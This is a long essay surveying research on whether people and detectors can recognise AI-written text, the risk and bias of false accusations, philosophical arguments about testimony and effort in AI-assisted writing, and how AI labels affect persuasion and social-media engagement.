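Early studies found that people were hardly better than chance at telling AI-written text from human writing. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, showed 4,600 people profiles of the kind found on job, dating and holiday-rental sites, some written by people and some by models of the time. Participants correctly identified the source 50 to 52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers did not help, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they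 were right.

Participants tended to make the same mistakes, so they were not guessing at random. They took grammatical errors, long words and unusual word pairs as signs of AI, but all three were more common in the human profiles. They took talk of family and the word "I" as signs of a person, but both were equally common in both kinds of profile. Nonsensical or repetitive passages were a valid sign of AI. A rule based only on those two features would have been right 58.8% of the time, so the misleading signs cancelled out most of the benefit of noticing the valid ones.

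Expertise in a subject does not seem to be enough to tell AI-written text from human writing. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study by Hadan and colleagues in which peer reviewers judged abstracts from their own field and did no better than chance.

Practice with AI writing may make people better at spotting it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine freelancers to judge 60 articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by GPT-4o under the same headlines. Four of the nine did not use AI for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged 52% of the human ones, and rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. The other five often used AI for writing or editing. They caught 93% of the AI articles and flagged about 4% of the human ones. These five then judged 240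 more articles, some by other models and some that the researchers had altered to make them harder to spot. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of the five was wrong about one.

Those who did not write with AI took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of it, while frequent users knew which words models overuse. Frequent users also noticed when every expert in an article spoke in the same voice. One spotted the invented names, and 63% of the GPT-4o articles did feature an Emily or a Sarah. Vocabulary sometimes misled even the frequent users, typically when a journalist had used a word like "crucial".

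This result does not mean that any regular ChatGPT user can reliably spot AI text. Most readers judge alone, which is far less reliable than a majority vote of five. One of the five caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a more advanced model, and none of the altered ones. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one round. The researchers found one excellent judge among their first five recruits and then hired four people with similar backgrounds, so the study shows that such readers exist but not how common they are among frequent users.

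Studies from 2026 suggest that readers in general are no better than they were:

- In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants gave human and AI news passages almost the same average score for how machine-like they seemed. Those who said that they knew more about fake news were more accurate.
- In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognised 58.6% of fabricated AI texts as AI-written but only 44.6% of truthful ones, which is worse than guessing.
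- Two raters did fairly well at picking out AI-written survey answers in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They passed 11 respondents whom the researchers' other checks had flagged and suspected 6 whom those checks had cleared. The researchers expect this method to work only "for the moment".

The first two studies included GPT-4o, released in 2024, and o1-pro came out late that year. It is unclear whether frequent users would be as good at recognising text from the models of late 2026.

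### How well software can tell

Most AI-text detectors either measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since models tend to pick likely words, or use a classifier trained on many examples of human and AI writing. Early detectors were inaccurate. When Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 of them in 2023, none reached 80% accuracy.

Russell and colleagues independently tested five detectors on their 300 articles, although Pangram and GPTZero gave them free access. Pangram, a commercial classifier, detected 98% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones. GPTZero detected 85% and wrongly flagged 0.7%. The three free detectors detected between 15% and 80%. The altered articles were the hardest to detect. GPTZero detected fewer than half of them, and Pangram detected 90% but wrongly flagged 2 of the 30 human articles in that batch.

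Such small false-positive rates are uncertain. Pangram's 2% is three articles out of 150, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to nearly 6%. The human articles were all professional American journalism, so the test does not show how often Pangram would flag a student's essay or a forum comment. Every article was written either by a journalist or by a model, but many real texts are a mixture, and the correct verdict for those is not obvious.

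Wikipedia's editors accept that AI detectors are more accurate than guessing but advise against relying on them alone. The University of Calgary (2025) does not encourage using them, partly because of false positives.

### A thousand posts

How many accusations are wrong depends on how many of the texts are AI-written, as well as on the judge's skill. Suppose a site has 1,000 new posts, 200 written by models and 800 by people. An imaginary reader flags 70% of the AI posts and 20% of the human ones, while an imaginary detector flags 95% and 1%. The table adds the two groups of freelancers, assuming they would judge these posts as accurately as they judged the first 60 articles.

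| Who judges | AI posts flagged (of 200) | Human posts flagged (of 800) | Accusations | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers who don't write with AI | 113 | 414 | 527 | 79% |
| Imaginary reader | 140 | 160 | 300 | 53% |
| Freelancers who often write with AI | 185 | 32 | 217 | 15% |
| Imaginary detector | 190 | 8 | 198 | 4% |

The imaginary reader flags 70% of the AI posts and 20% of the human ones, but more than half of the accusations are wrong because there are four times as many human posts. The freelancers in the top row would do no better by flagging posts at random, since 80% of those flags would fall on human posts.

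On a site where models wrote only 20 of the 1,000 posts, the same reader would make 210 accusations, 196 of them wrong. The detector would flag about 29 posts, a third of them wrongly. If models wrote 800 of the posts, only 40 of the reader's 600 accusations would be wrong. Forums that use detectors to reject or label posts therefore need a rough idea of how much AI text they receive before they can tell how many human-written posts they are misjudging.

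Wikipedia's editors don't account for the share of pages that are AI-written in a rule of thumb they draw from Russell and colleagues' study. They reason that heavy AI users are right about 90% of the time, so one who tags ten pages as AI-written has probably made one false accusation. This works if about half of the pages they check are AI-written. Among the 1,000 posts above, 200 of which are AI-written, a person who is right about 90% of each kind makes 180 correct accusations and 80 false ones, so about three in ten accusations are wrong.

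### Who gets accused

The risk of a false accusation grows each time a person's work goes through a detector. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a student who hands in 40 pieces of honest work would have a 33% chance of at least one accusation if the errors were random. They probably aren't, because a detector will repeatedly flag a student whose natural style resembles a model's and never flag most of their classmates.

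Furze reports that false positives are far more common for people writing in a second language and for autistic students with a structured style. This is plausible for detectors that measure predictability, since people with a smaller vocabulary use more common words and safer sentences. Newer classifiers may have reduced the problem, but tests on professional journalists cannot show whether they have. Human judges have some statistical grounds for suspecting second-language writers. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of papers from countries without an English-speaking majority were AI-assisted in 2025, against 37% from countries with one. Even so, by that estimate, a reader who suspected every paper from the first group would be wrong about more than a quarter of them.

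Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, tested whether a writer's identity affects how much readers suspect them of using AI. Across three experiments, a total of 940 participants read press releases under the names and photos of invented freelancers and judged whether each freelancer had used AI. People wrote all the press releases, but the researchers edited half by hand to sound more like AI, with longer words and more elaborate phrases.

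| Name and photo suggested | Participants who thought the text was AI-generated |
|---|---|
| A man / a woman | 42.2% / 35.3% |
| A white man / a Black man | 40.2% / 37.2% |
| An East Asian man / a white American man | 42.0% / 35.1% |

Men drew more suspicion than women, mainly when the text had been edited to sound like AI. The difference between Black and white freelancers could be due to chance. East Asian freelancers drew more suspicion than white Americans, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for writing style. The differences between groups are modest compared with the overall rate of false accusations, which was more than a third of judgements in every group. However, the researchers had encouraged suspicion by mentioning AI and editing half of the texts to sound like it.

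Participants who felt sure that a person had written a press release rated their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at 70 to 80 out of 100, while those who felt sure that AI had written it rated theirs at about 40. The drop was similar whatever the freelancer's sex, race or nationality. Some of it may have occurred because participants thought a press release was bad and concluded that AI had written it, as some of Dibia's reviewers did with books.

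Vistasp Karbhari, commenting on Furze's essay, reports that a detector rated some of Karbhari's work from the early 1990s as 70 to 80% AI-written. Writers with work that old can point to its date as a defence, but students can't. According to Furze, around two-thirds of teachers use detection tools. Some students now save every version of what they write in case they have to prove that it is theirs.

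## Whether it matters who chose the words

A student who saves every version of an essay can prove that a person chose its words, but the proof matters only if readers have a reason to care. Some people think they have none, since a text is equally true and useful whoever wrote it. Readers who refuse AI-generated text even when it is accurate argue that nobody vouches for it, that nobody put effort into it, or that they could have got the same thing from a chatbot themselves.

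Any of these arguments can sound convincing when the example is a careless blog post. Five harder cases, all invented, are a better test:

- **The footbridge.** A walker posts a warning that the footbridge on the north path is down. Someone who has never been there asks a chatbot for a realistic warning about the path and posts the identical sentence, which happens to be true.
- **The plumber.** A plumber dictates ten minutes of advice on frozen pipes, and a model cuts the repetitions and puts the rest in order.
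- **The translation.** A doctor in Lisbon writes an article in Portuguese, and a model translates it into English.
- **The speech.** A minister delivers a speech that a human speechwriter wrote.
- **The checked guide.** A charity worker has a model write a guide to claiming housing benefit, then checks every claim in it against the official rules.

### Who stands behind the words

In philosophy, testimony is an assertion that a person vouches for and can answer questions about. People depend on it for most of what they know, because they can't check everything themselves. TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued from this that AI-generated text cannot replace a person's writing:

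1. When people share words, they care mainly about the thinking that produced them.
2. As of 2025, a language model's text has no such thinking behind it.
3. So a model's text cannot do what a person's text does in communication.

TsviBT concluded that nobody should share a model's text as if a person had written it, and that readers shouldn't read it that way.

The footbridge is a counterexample to one objection to the first premise, that readers meet only the words and never the thinking, so identical texts must have identical effects on them. The walker wrote the warning because the bridge was down, but the chatbot would have produced the same sentence if the bridge had been standing. A reader who knows where each warning came from should trust only the walker's, although both are true. The walker can also say whether a bicycle would get across the stream, and the neighbours will trust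 the walker a little less if the warning turns out to be false.

TsviBT adds that people need to trace claims to their source. If two people separately report that somebody is a liar, they may both be repeating what a third person told them, in which case there is only one accusation. A model's text tends to mix claims from many places with no indication of where they came from, although this complaint applies less to chatbots that link to their sources.

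How much the origin of a text matters depends on what the reader has to take on trust. A commenter on the essay compared two imaginary posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous mathematical claim. The other is a collection of veterans' accounts of human rights abuses in Vietnam. If a model had written both posts, the number would be just as valuable, because anyone with a computer could check it, but the accounts would be worthless. Most writing falls between these. The plumber's advice includes general facts that a reader can look up and observations from cold houses that a reader has no way to check.

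The same commenter had doubts about an essay written with Claude's help, because it contained lines such as a memory of being online as a teenager. The author then published the draft from before Claude's involvement, which had the same lines word for word. The memory was honest, but readers of the finished essay could not have known that.

Readers of personal messages mostly want the sender's thoughts and feelings. When one of Nakano and colleagues' participants learned that AI had helped write a letter of encouragement, they had only wanted "some words of encouragement in their own voice" from the sender. *"ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text"*, a 2026 study of AI-assisted romantic messages, found that senders and recipients tend to disagree about what makes a message sincere. Many senders thought the feeling was enough, and one argued, "It's still real if I mean what I'm saying". Recipients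 often cared about the effort of finding the words. One asked of a partner, "Couldn't he have put even a LITTLE soul into the apology?" Some recipients were reassured that the sender had tried to get the message right, but far more reacted badly.

### Whether a model can vouch for anything

Several commenters rejected TsviBT's second premise, that no thinking lies behind a model's text. They pointed out that models already laid out the steps of a task, corrected themselves and looked up information. TsviBT replied that models may have whatever mental states they need for grammar, or for knowing that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq, but lack the deeper ones from which people form new concepts. This reply depends on what models can do, and they have become much more capable since 2025, so the premise is now harder to defend.

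Philosophers have not settled the question. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the dispute to old disagreements about what language and cognition are. *Do LLMs Speak?* (Leighton, 2026) argues that people on both sides conflate separate questions about meaning and agency.

A narrower question is whether a model can assert something. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) identifies three reasons why it can't under standard theories of testimony. A machine doesn't intend to inform anybody, nobody can hold it responsible for its output, and people can rely on it as they rely on a bridge but can't trust it as they trust a friend, who could betray them.

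A model could have beliefs and still fail some of these tests. The journal article *AI assertion* argues that a speaker can make assertions only if the people it deals with can sanction it for them. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that cooperative speakers must care about getting things right for the people they talk to, and that present models don't. Others are more open to the idea that models make assertions. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds weighty considerations on both sides, and Neri Marsili, announcing a talk at ArgLab, a philosophy laboratory in Lisbon, held that models make assertions in one sense but not in another.

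Even if machines can't give testimony, people can learn from their output. Freiman discusses the philosopher Fricker's example of recorded train announcements, which Fricker calls "fake testimony". A passenger who discovers that no live person is speaking still has good reason to believe the announcement. A text with no thinking behind it can therefore inform people, so TsviBT's third step is too strong. But passengers believe the recording partly because a railway company is responsible for it, and there may be nobody responsible for a chatbot answer pasted by a stranger.

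TsviBT also argues that even if models turn out to have minds, a model's text "is not your testimony", so a person who posts it under their own name is passing off somebody else's assertion. This raises the question of whether people can make words their own by adopting them.

O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026), in *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, answer that they can, using the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between three roles that one person usually combines. The animator physically produces the words, the author composes them, and the principal is the party whose position the words express and who answers for them. When a lawyer reads out a client's statement to the press, the client is the principal, whoever wrote it. O'Driscoll and McGreal conclude that a model can do much of the composing but that the principal must be a human. On this view, the housing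 guide is the charity worker's testimony if the worker is prepared to answer for it.

TsviBT argues that adopting a model's words is not enough, for two reasons. First, choices of word, emphasis and structure show how a person understands a subject, so readers learn less when a model makes those choices. Second, someone whose AI text contains something surprising either hasn't investigated it thoroughly, and so doesn't know enough to post it, or has, and could write something better themselves.

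The second half of the dilemma is doubtful, since the charity worker may know the rules thoroughly and still write slowly or badly. However, some evidence suggests that people who skip the writing understand what they sign less well. *Why you should almost never use AI to write anything*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the essayist Paul Graham's remark that "Putting ideas into words is a severe test" and his estimate that half the ideas in an essay come during the writing. The worker's check would catch a false sentence in the guide but might not catch an omission, such as an exception the model never mentioned. Someone writing the guide from the rules would be more likely to come across that exception.

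Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, ran two experiments with 30 and 96 participants and found that people did not see themselves as the owners or authors of text an AI had generated for them, but still did not publicly credit the AI. Publishers agree that a model can't be an author, and this rule may add to the problem. *The question of AI authorship* (2026) observes that some people respond by claiming the model's output as their own, which the rule is supposed to prevent. A name on a text is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that someone will take responsibility for it.

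TsviBT accepts that people who check a model's text properly will usually change a lot of it, and that the objection gets weaker the more they change.

### What effort tells a reader

Some readers object to how little effort AI text takes to produce, rather than to who chose the words. Writing takes time, so someone who writes something presumably thought it was worth that time, which gives others a reason to read it. A model can produce two polished pages in seconds, so polish and length no longer show that anyone thought the text was worthwhile.

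Another argument is based on fairness. In *The social contract of writing*, Larsson holds that readers give up their time and that the writer owes them some in return, and reports spending much of a day on the essay to meet that obligation. The two arguments can lead to different conclusions. If a friend recommends an excellent AI-generated article, the reader has evidence that it is worth reading, but may still feel that the writer has not done their share.

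People judge others by the effort they seem to have made. *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six preregistered studies, with 3,935 British participants, on how people see those who use AI for tasks such as writing wedding vows and personal messages. The University of Kent's summary of the research, which has the same title, warns that AI saves time but that using it for more social tasks may damage a person's reputation. *A Costly Co-Pilot?* reports four studies with 1,219 people in three countries, in which participants thought that people who used AI for a task had a worse moral character than those who did it unaided. The paper links this to a perceived lack of effort.

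Effort does not explain the whole reaction, at least when people judge their own work. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) found that people loved their AI-assisted creative work less than work they had made alone and considered it less authentic. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for how much effort people felt they had put in, while the difference in perceived quality disappeared. So a writer could work hard on a text with AI and still feel that it was not their own.

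The best evidence that easily produced text destroys useful information comes from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click, and the researchers could see who used it, although employers couldn't.

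They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well each was tailored to the job. A proposal that nearly copied another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application. That time averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT, so even a little effort was informative.

| | Before ChatGPT | After AI tools spread |
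|---|---|---|
| Average score of proposals | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 for those written with the site's tool) |
| Price cut that helped a worker as much as a typical rise in score | $26 | $15 |
| When a worker spent longer on a proposal | The score rose | The score rose less, and fell for proposals written with the tool |
| Whether the score predicted a five-star job | Yes | No |

The figures for the period after AI tools spread come from applications made after March 2024, and a "typical rise" means one standard deviation. The time workers spent on an application still predicted how well they did the job, but employers couldn't see that time and could no longer infer it from the proposal.

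Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Good workers lost out because they could no longer show that they were good. Employers came out slightly ahead because lower wages more than made up for the weaker workers. The simulation probably exaggerates what has happened so far, since employers in the real data still gave some weight to proposals. Galdin and Silbert also acknowledge that Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, who studied a similar setting, found evidence against the idea that employers read applications as signals of effort.

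Applying this to other writing raises two difficulties. First, effort was useful in hiring because it predicted that the freelancer would finish the job. An essay that took a month can still be wrong, so effort is weaker evidence of a sound argument than of a keen freelancer. Second, effort can go into something other than the wording. The charity worker may have spent a day checking the guide, which a reader who judges effort by the prose would miss.

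Refusing AI-generated text does not restore the lost information either. Since employers could not tell which proposals came from the tool, they gave less weight to tailoring in all of them, including those that workers had written themselves. Readers who can't reliably recognise AI text have the same problem.

### "Just send me the prompt"

The prompt argument is that a sender who asks a model for an essay has contributed only the request. The reader could have got the rest from a model too, so the longer text takes more of their time without giving them anything new. TsviBT makes this complaint in passing, and others have made it their main point. In *The human input is more interesting*, Hidde quotes the computer scientist Clayton Ramsey, who thinks the output has "less substance than the prompt". The booking-system memo fits this description well, since the colleague needed only the manager's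 five notes.

In *Just Posting Some Prompts*, Panickssery quotes two further versions. The finance writer Byrne Hobart wants the prompt so that ChatGPT can write the essay around Hobart's own interests. Jacob Falkovich addresses people who prompt carefully and have already told the model their whole argument and why it matters to them. Falkovich asks why Claude should be "the only one who hears what you wanted to say". On this view, a detailed prompt is already a piece of writing and only needs publishing.

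Panickssery noticed that nobody seemed to be publishing prompts, and posted the instructions for eleven AI-written research reports. Five were Panickssery's original prompts. The other six were longer specifications Claude had written from prompts Panickssery could not recover. When Panickssery posted *Just Posting Some Prompts* on LessWrong, an automated check rejected it under a rule against text that a model has generated, co-written or edited. The testimony argument supports this kind of rule.

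The eleven examples show where the argument works. One prompt asks for a comparison of criminal law in eleven Western countries, covering matters such as bail, double jeopardy and police interrogation. The prompt contains no facts about any of these countries, while the report has a table for each topic and cites court cases. A reader could generate a similar report, but would have to wait hours while the model did the research, and would then have an unchecked report of their own. The argument is much stronger against the memo, for which the model did no research.

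Sometimes there is no single prompt to send. One of TsviBT's commenters pointed out that a text may come out of a long exchange with a model, and that a reader without the context could not reproduce it. The sender may also have chosen the text from several versions, which is a contribution, though usually a smaller one than writing it.

But a prompt can show that the conclusion came before the research. One of Panickssery's specifications calls for a paper titled "The Prisoner's Dilemma is Good" that argues for the title's claim, and another tells the model to argue that industrialisation has greatly reduced inequality. Someone who reads only the finished report sees evidence leading to a conclusion, and might read it more sceptically after seeing the instruction. This is a good reason to publish the prompt alongside the text, even when the model added a lot.

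### Judging ideas on their merits

The main reply to all three arguments is that readers should judge a text by what it contains. O'Driscoll and McGreal connect this to *isegoria*, an ancient Greek principle that everyone has a right to have their views heard on their merits. They also cite the philosopher David Gunkel, who thinks readers may benefit when a text has no author whose true meaning they must work out, because they can concentrate on the text and their own interpretation of it.

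This reply is strongest for texts that a reader has read and can check. A valid proof is still valid if a model wrote it. The reply is weaker when people are deciding what to read, because there are far more texts than they have time for and they need some way to guess which are worth reading. Origin is a rough guide, like a newspaper's name. The reply is also weaker after reading, because readers usually leave some claims unchecked, and the text's origin affects how far to believe them. A historian who learns that a colleague has invented sources before will doubt the colleague's new article even after reading it carefully.

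Defenders of the merit reply are right to complain about a different reaction, in which a reader judges the same flaw more harshly in a text that seems AI-written. There may be a reason to do this with a missing citation, since models invent citations. But a reader who does it with a clumsy paragraph is just marking the text down for its origin, as participants do in the label experiments.

Refusing to read text that sounds machine-written also harms some writers more than others. A researcher working in a second language, or a parent with half an hour in the evening, may have ideas but no time to express them well. O'Driscoll and McGreal argue that AI can let more such people take on the role of principal, because they supply the ideas and the model helps with the wording. A reader who rejects everything that sounds machine-written will reject some of their work without considering the ideas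 in it.

Opponents answer that these writers should publish their rough version. TsviBT would rather read someone struggling to express a true thought than a smooth text that has lost it, and Larsson promises to cherish every typo. Hiring on Freelancer.com offers a little support for this view. Before ChatGPT, employers there paid extra for tailored proposals but showed no clear preference for those that scored higher on general qualities, including clear English, a professional tone and relevant experience. But employers hiring coders are unusually forgiving of poor English. A journal editor or an admissions tutor may well prefer the smoother text, and a writer whose work has been rejected for its English has little reason to believe that readers now want the mistakes.

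### The comparison with ghostwriters

*If using ChatGPT is cheating, what about ghostwriting?* shows that people have long objected to ghostwriting, although people who use AI to write often say that nobody minds when politicians use speechwriters. Anderson, an English professor writing a history of ghostwriting, found the word in a 1908 newspaper story about a writer who earned $5,000 for helping a society woman with a book. In the mid-twentieth century, some scholars still used "forgery" as a synonym. When the actor Millie Bobby Brown published a ghostwritten novel in 2023, one critic told Brown to be ashamed. Whoopi Goldberg admits at the end of her own ghostwritten book that she had meant to write it alone.

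The comparison still shows that a person can take responsibility for words that somebody else chose. If a minister's speech contains a false figure, reporters question the minister, and it would be odd for the minister to answer that the speech was not theirs. If that is right, text is not worthless as testimony merely because its sender did not write it.

But ghostwriting differs from AI writing in who can be blamed for errors and in how much it costs. A ghostwriter is a second person who may have to answer for mistakes. Ghostwriters' contracts often include a warranty that the work is original, and Anderson reports that when Kristi Noem's memoir wrongly suggested a meeting with Kim Jong Un, Noem blamed the ghostwriter. A model can't be held responsible in this way, so either the sender is responsible for an error in AI-generated text or nobody is. The most expensive ghostwriters earn hundreds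 of thousands of dollars for a book. A client who pays that much has shown that the text mattered to them, so the effort argument does not apply to ghostwriting as it does to a free chatbot. A commenter on TsviBT's essay argued that passing off a ghostwriter's text is open to nearly the same objections but was never a problem on this scale because ghostwriters were expensive.

In the interviews and answers that Draxler and colleagues collected, people justified using AI and human ghostwriters in similar ways. But people judge others more harshly for using AI than for using human help. In *Judgements of research co-created by generative AI*, participants found it much less morally acceptable (by 0.78 standard deviations) for a scientist to delegate research to a language model than to a person. They also expected the model's work to be worse, which may explain part of the difference.

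Some messages lose their point when the sender has an AI or another person write them. In February 2023, after a fatal shooting at Michigan State University, Vanderbilt University emailed its students about the importance of caring for one another, with a note in small type at the bottom that the text was paraphrased from ChatGPT. Students were furious, and one called it "a sick and twisted irony" to have a computer write about community. The university had vouched for the email and disclosed the AI, and everything in it may have been true, but the students wanted evidence that somebody had thought about the deaths. An email that credited a hired writer might have offended them too.

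### The five cases

The table shows whether each text is acceptable under each argument. The testimony argument has two columns because its two forms give different answers. In TsviBT's stricter form, readers need the sender's own words, while in the other, the sender only has to vouch for the words.

| Case | Sender's own words | Sender vouches | Effort | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's footbridge warning | No | No | No | No, the prompt would show that the warning was made up |
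| The plumber's tidied dictation | Mostly | Yes, if the plumber reads it through | Yes | Only if the tidying saves the reader time |
| The translated article | No | Partly, since the doctor may be unable to check the English | Yes | Only with the Portuguese attached |
| The minister's speech | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The charity worker's checked guide | No | Yes | Yes, but the reader can't see it | Yes, since the prompt leaves out the checking |

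The strict form of the testimony argument excludes too much, including the minister's speech and nearly every translated book, which few readers would give up. It makes sense for apologies, love letters and condolences, where the choice of words is part of what the sender gives, and perhaps for poems. For most informative writing, requiring somebody to vouch for the text serves the same purpose without excluding such speeches and translations.

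The footbridge is the hardest case for the merit reply. Both warnings are accurate, and nothing in the wording favours either, so a reader who looks only at content must treat them alike. But one of them is a guess, and a walker who acts on guesses will eventually take a long detour around a standing bridge or set out for one that is down. To avoid this, a defender of the merit reply has to let readers count a text's origin as evidence about any claim they can't check, and so has to accept much of the testimony argument.

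The plumber and the doctor suffer most from a blanket refusal to read AI-written text, because both have something to say from experience and the model changed only the form. A reader who wants more assurance could ask for the recording or the Portuguese text, and the doctor could have an English-speaking colleague read the translation. The prompt argument is also compatible with these texts if the sender attaches the original, which takes almost no effort. Readers who put the original through their own chatbot would then get a version they had asked for, which most people mind less.

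The checked guide is acceptable under every argument except the strictest, but it looks exactly like an unchecked one. The charity worker could add a note saying that every claim agrees with the official rules, but a model could write that note just as easily. Readers who know the worker's record can believe the note, but a link to the rules beside each claim would help strangers more.

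## How aversion affects what spreads

Someone who suspects that the charity worker's housing guide is AI-written may never open it. Others may open it but not believe it, or believe it but not share it. Moderators of a forum with strict rules may refuse to publish it. These outcomes do not always occur together, because a reader can think less of a text and still act on it.

### Opening a text

Researchers know least about whether readers open a text at all, because most experiments put the text in front of people and pay them to read it. Some people say they give up on AI-written text. In a February thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, NickLaing (2026) asked other members *How much of a post are you comfortable for AI to write?* One replied that when they recognise AI text, "my motivation to go through it drops immediately". Others would accept a post written entirely by AI if a person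 had checked it. People who join a thread on AI writing probably have stronger views than most readers.

The little experimental evidence available suggests that aversion does not make people stop reading. In *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024), participants given AI-assisted or AI-generated articles were more willing to continue reading than those given journalists' articles. The researchers attributed this extra interest to curiosity, which has probably faded since 2024, and participants were no more willing to read AI-generated news in future. Abel and Johnson likewise found that an AI label did not reduce what people would give up to finish a story. Participants in both studies had already started reading, so neither result shows how many people would have clicked on the text.

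### Believing it

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether a label makes an argument less convincing. In July 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, from 0 to 100. Participants then read a message in favour of the policy and rated their support again. GPT-4o had written all the messages, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and gave the rest no author.

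Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The increase with the AI label was 1.04 points smaller than with the human label and 0.11 points larger than with no label, but chance could explain both differences. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it. Participants had noticed the label, since 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it.

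Given its margin of error, the study cannot rule out that a message with an AI label is up to 2.9 points less persuasive than one with a human label, which would be nearly a third of the average gain. Older participants reacted about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one. But Gallegos and colleagues argue that the comparison with no label matters more, because a law requiring labels on AI text would leave human text unlabelled. In that comparison, the loss is unlikely to exceed 1.7 points. The study used policies on which few people had firm opinions, so the result may not hold for more divisive subjects.

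Other experiments seem to contradict this one. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the arguments were labeled as written by an AI instead of a human. However, people can rate an argument as unpersuasive and still be influenced by it. In another experiment in the survey, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its source less competent, but were just as willing to use or share the advice. Readers' low opinion of AI writing may therefore do little to protect them from misleading AI messages.

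In some settings an AI label seems to make a text more credible. Choi, Ghose and colleagues ran an experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales site, where the average car cost about $62,000 (*When AI Disclosure Backfires*). Some users saw a summary of other buyers' reviews that listed the car's strengths and weaknesses. Labeling the summary "AI-Generated" raised the rate of requests to see a dealer from 2.51% to 2.97%, but purchases fell from 70 to 38.

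Choi and colleagues think shoppers expected an AI to have worked through all the reviews, and so took the strengths and weaknesses it listed more seriously. On this account, the strengths brought them to the dealer and the weaknesses put them off buying. The explanation is plausible, but the numbers are small. When the summary listed only strengths, the label slightly reduced requests to see a dealer and barely affected purchases. Shoppers may care more about thoroughness than a person's voice in a summary of reviews, which would give them less reason to mind that a machine wrote it.

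Labels can also change what people believe about unlabeled texts. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on how platforms label AI content under EU law, cites research in which labels made people doubt true claims made with AI and trust misleading, unlabeled AI posts. Readers who get used to labels may assume that anything without one came from a person.

### Passing it on

On LinkedIn, AI-assisted posts without a label do no worse than other posts. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored 995,629 posts from June 2025 to February 2026 with EditLens, a model that rates from 0 to 1 how heavily AI has generated or edited a text. They compared each post with others by the same author, so an author's general popularity could not explain the results. A post that scored 0.1 higher received 1.5% more reactions and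 comments.

AI-assisted posts may have received more engagement for reasons other than their prose. They were longer, and longer posts attract more engagement. They also contained fewer links, and posts with a link received 17% less engagement than the same author's other posts. These differences, along with requests to comment or share and a few other features, accounted for 92% of the association between AI assistance and engagement. The remaining association was close to zero, so the AI wording itself seems not to have reduced engagement or raised it much.

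Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 authors over time. Those whose AI scores rose by at least 0.1 between the first and second half of their posting history got 5.6% more engagement per post and posted 10.7% more often. Those whose scores fell by at least 0.1 got 6.4% less engagement per post. Authors who want a post to spread may both use AI and promote the post harder, so this does not show that AI caused the gain. EditLens is imprecise and put 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT in its highest category, for fully AI-generated text. Engagement is also a poor measure of approval, since a comment complaining that a post is AI-written counts the same as a compliment.

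Engagement falls when viewers are told that AI was involved. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform required creators to disclose AI-generated content. It analysed 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts and found that disclosure reduced likes by 7 to 8%, according to a newsletter summary, Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. The researchers also ran eight preregistered experiments. The abstract attributes the fall mainly to viewers feeling less connected to the creator, and rules out doubts about quality and a general dislike of AI as explanations. Viewers thought that creators who used AI had put in less effort, and the fall disappeared when the AI tool looked difficult to use. The TikTok posts were videos and images, so the figure may differ for plain text.

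Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes two experiments at Copenhagen Business School that found a much larger penalty. Almost 700 people saw identical posts under different labels. For emotional posts, such as a travel influencer's sunset, the label "AI-generated" lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points and "AI-enhanced" lowered it by about 24. For informative posts, the drops were 27 and 13 points. Showing the "AI-enhanced" label only after people had seen an emotional post reduced the label's effect by about 13 points, but the delay did not help entirely AI-generated posts.

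The laboratory figures may be so much larger than TikTok's partly because reported feelings are easier to change than likes, and partly because participants in an experiment notice the label. Michael Wessel, one of the Copenhagen researchers, told Sørensen that many platforms design their labels to be easy to overlook, and cited Meta's figure that only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. A platform can use such labels to meet a legal requirement without losing much engagement. Label design has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when EU rules requiring labels on some AI content took effect.

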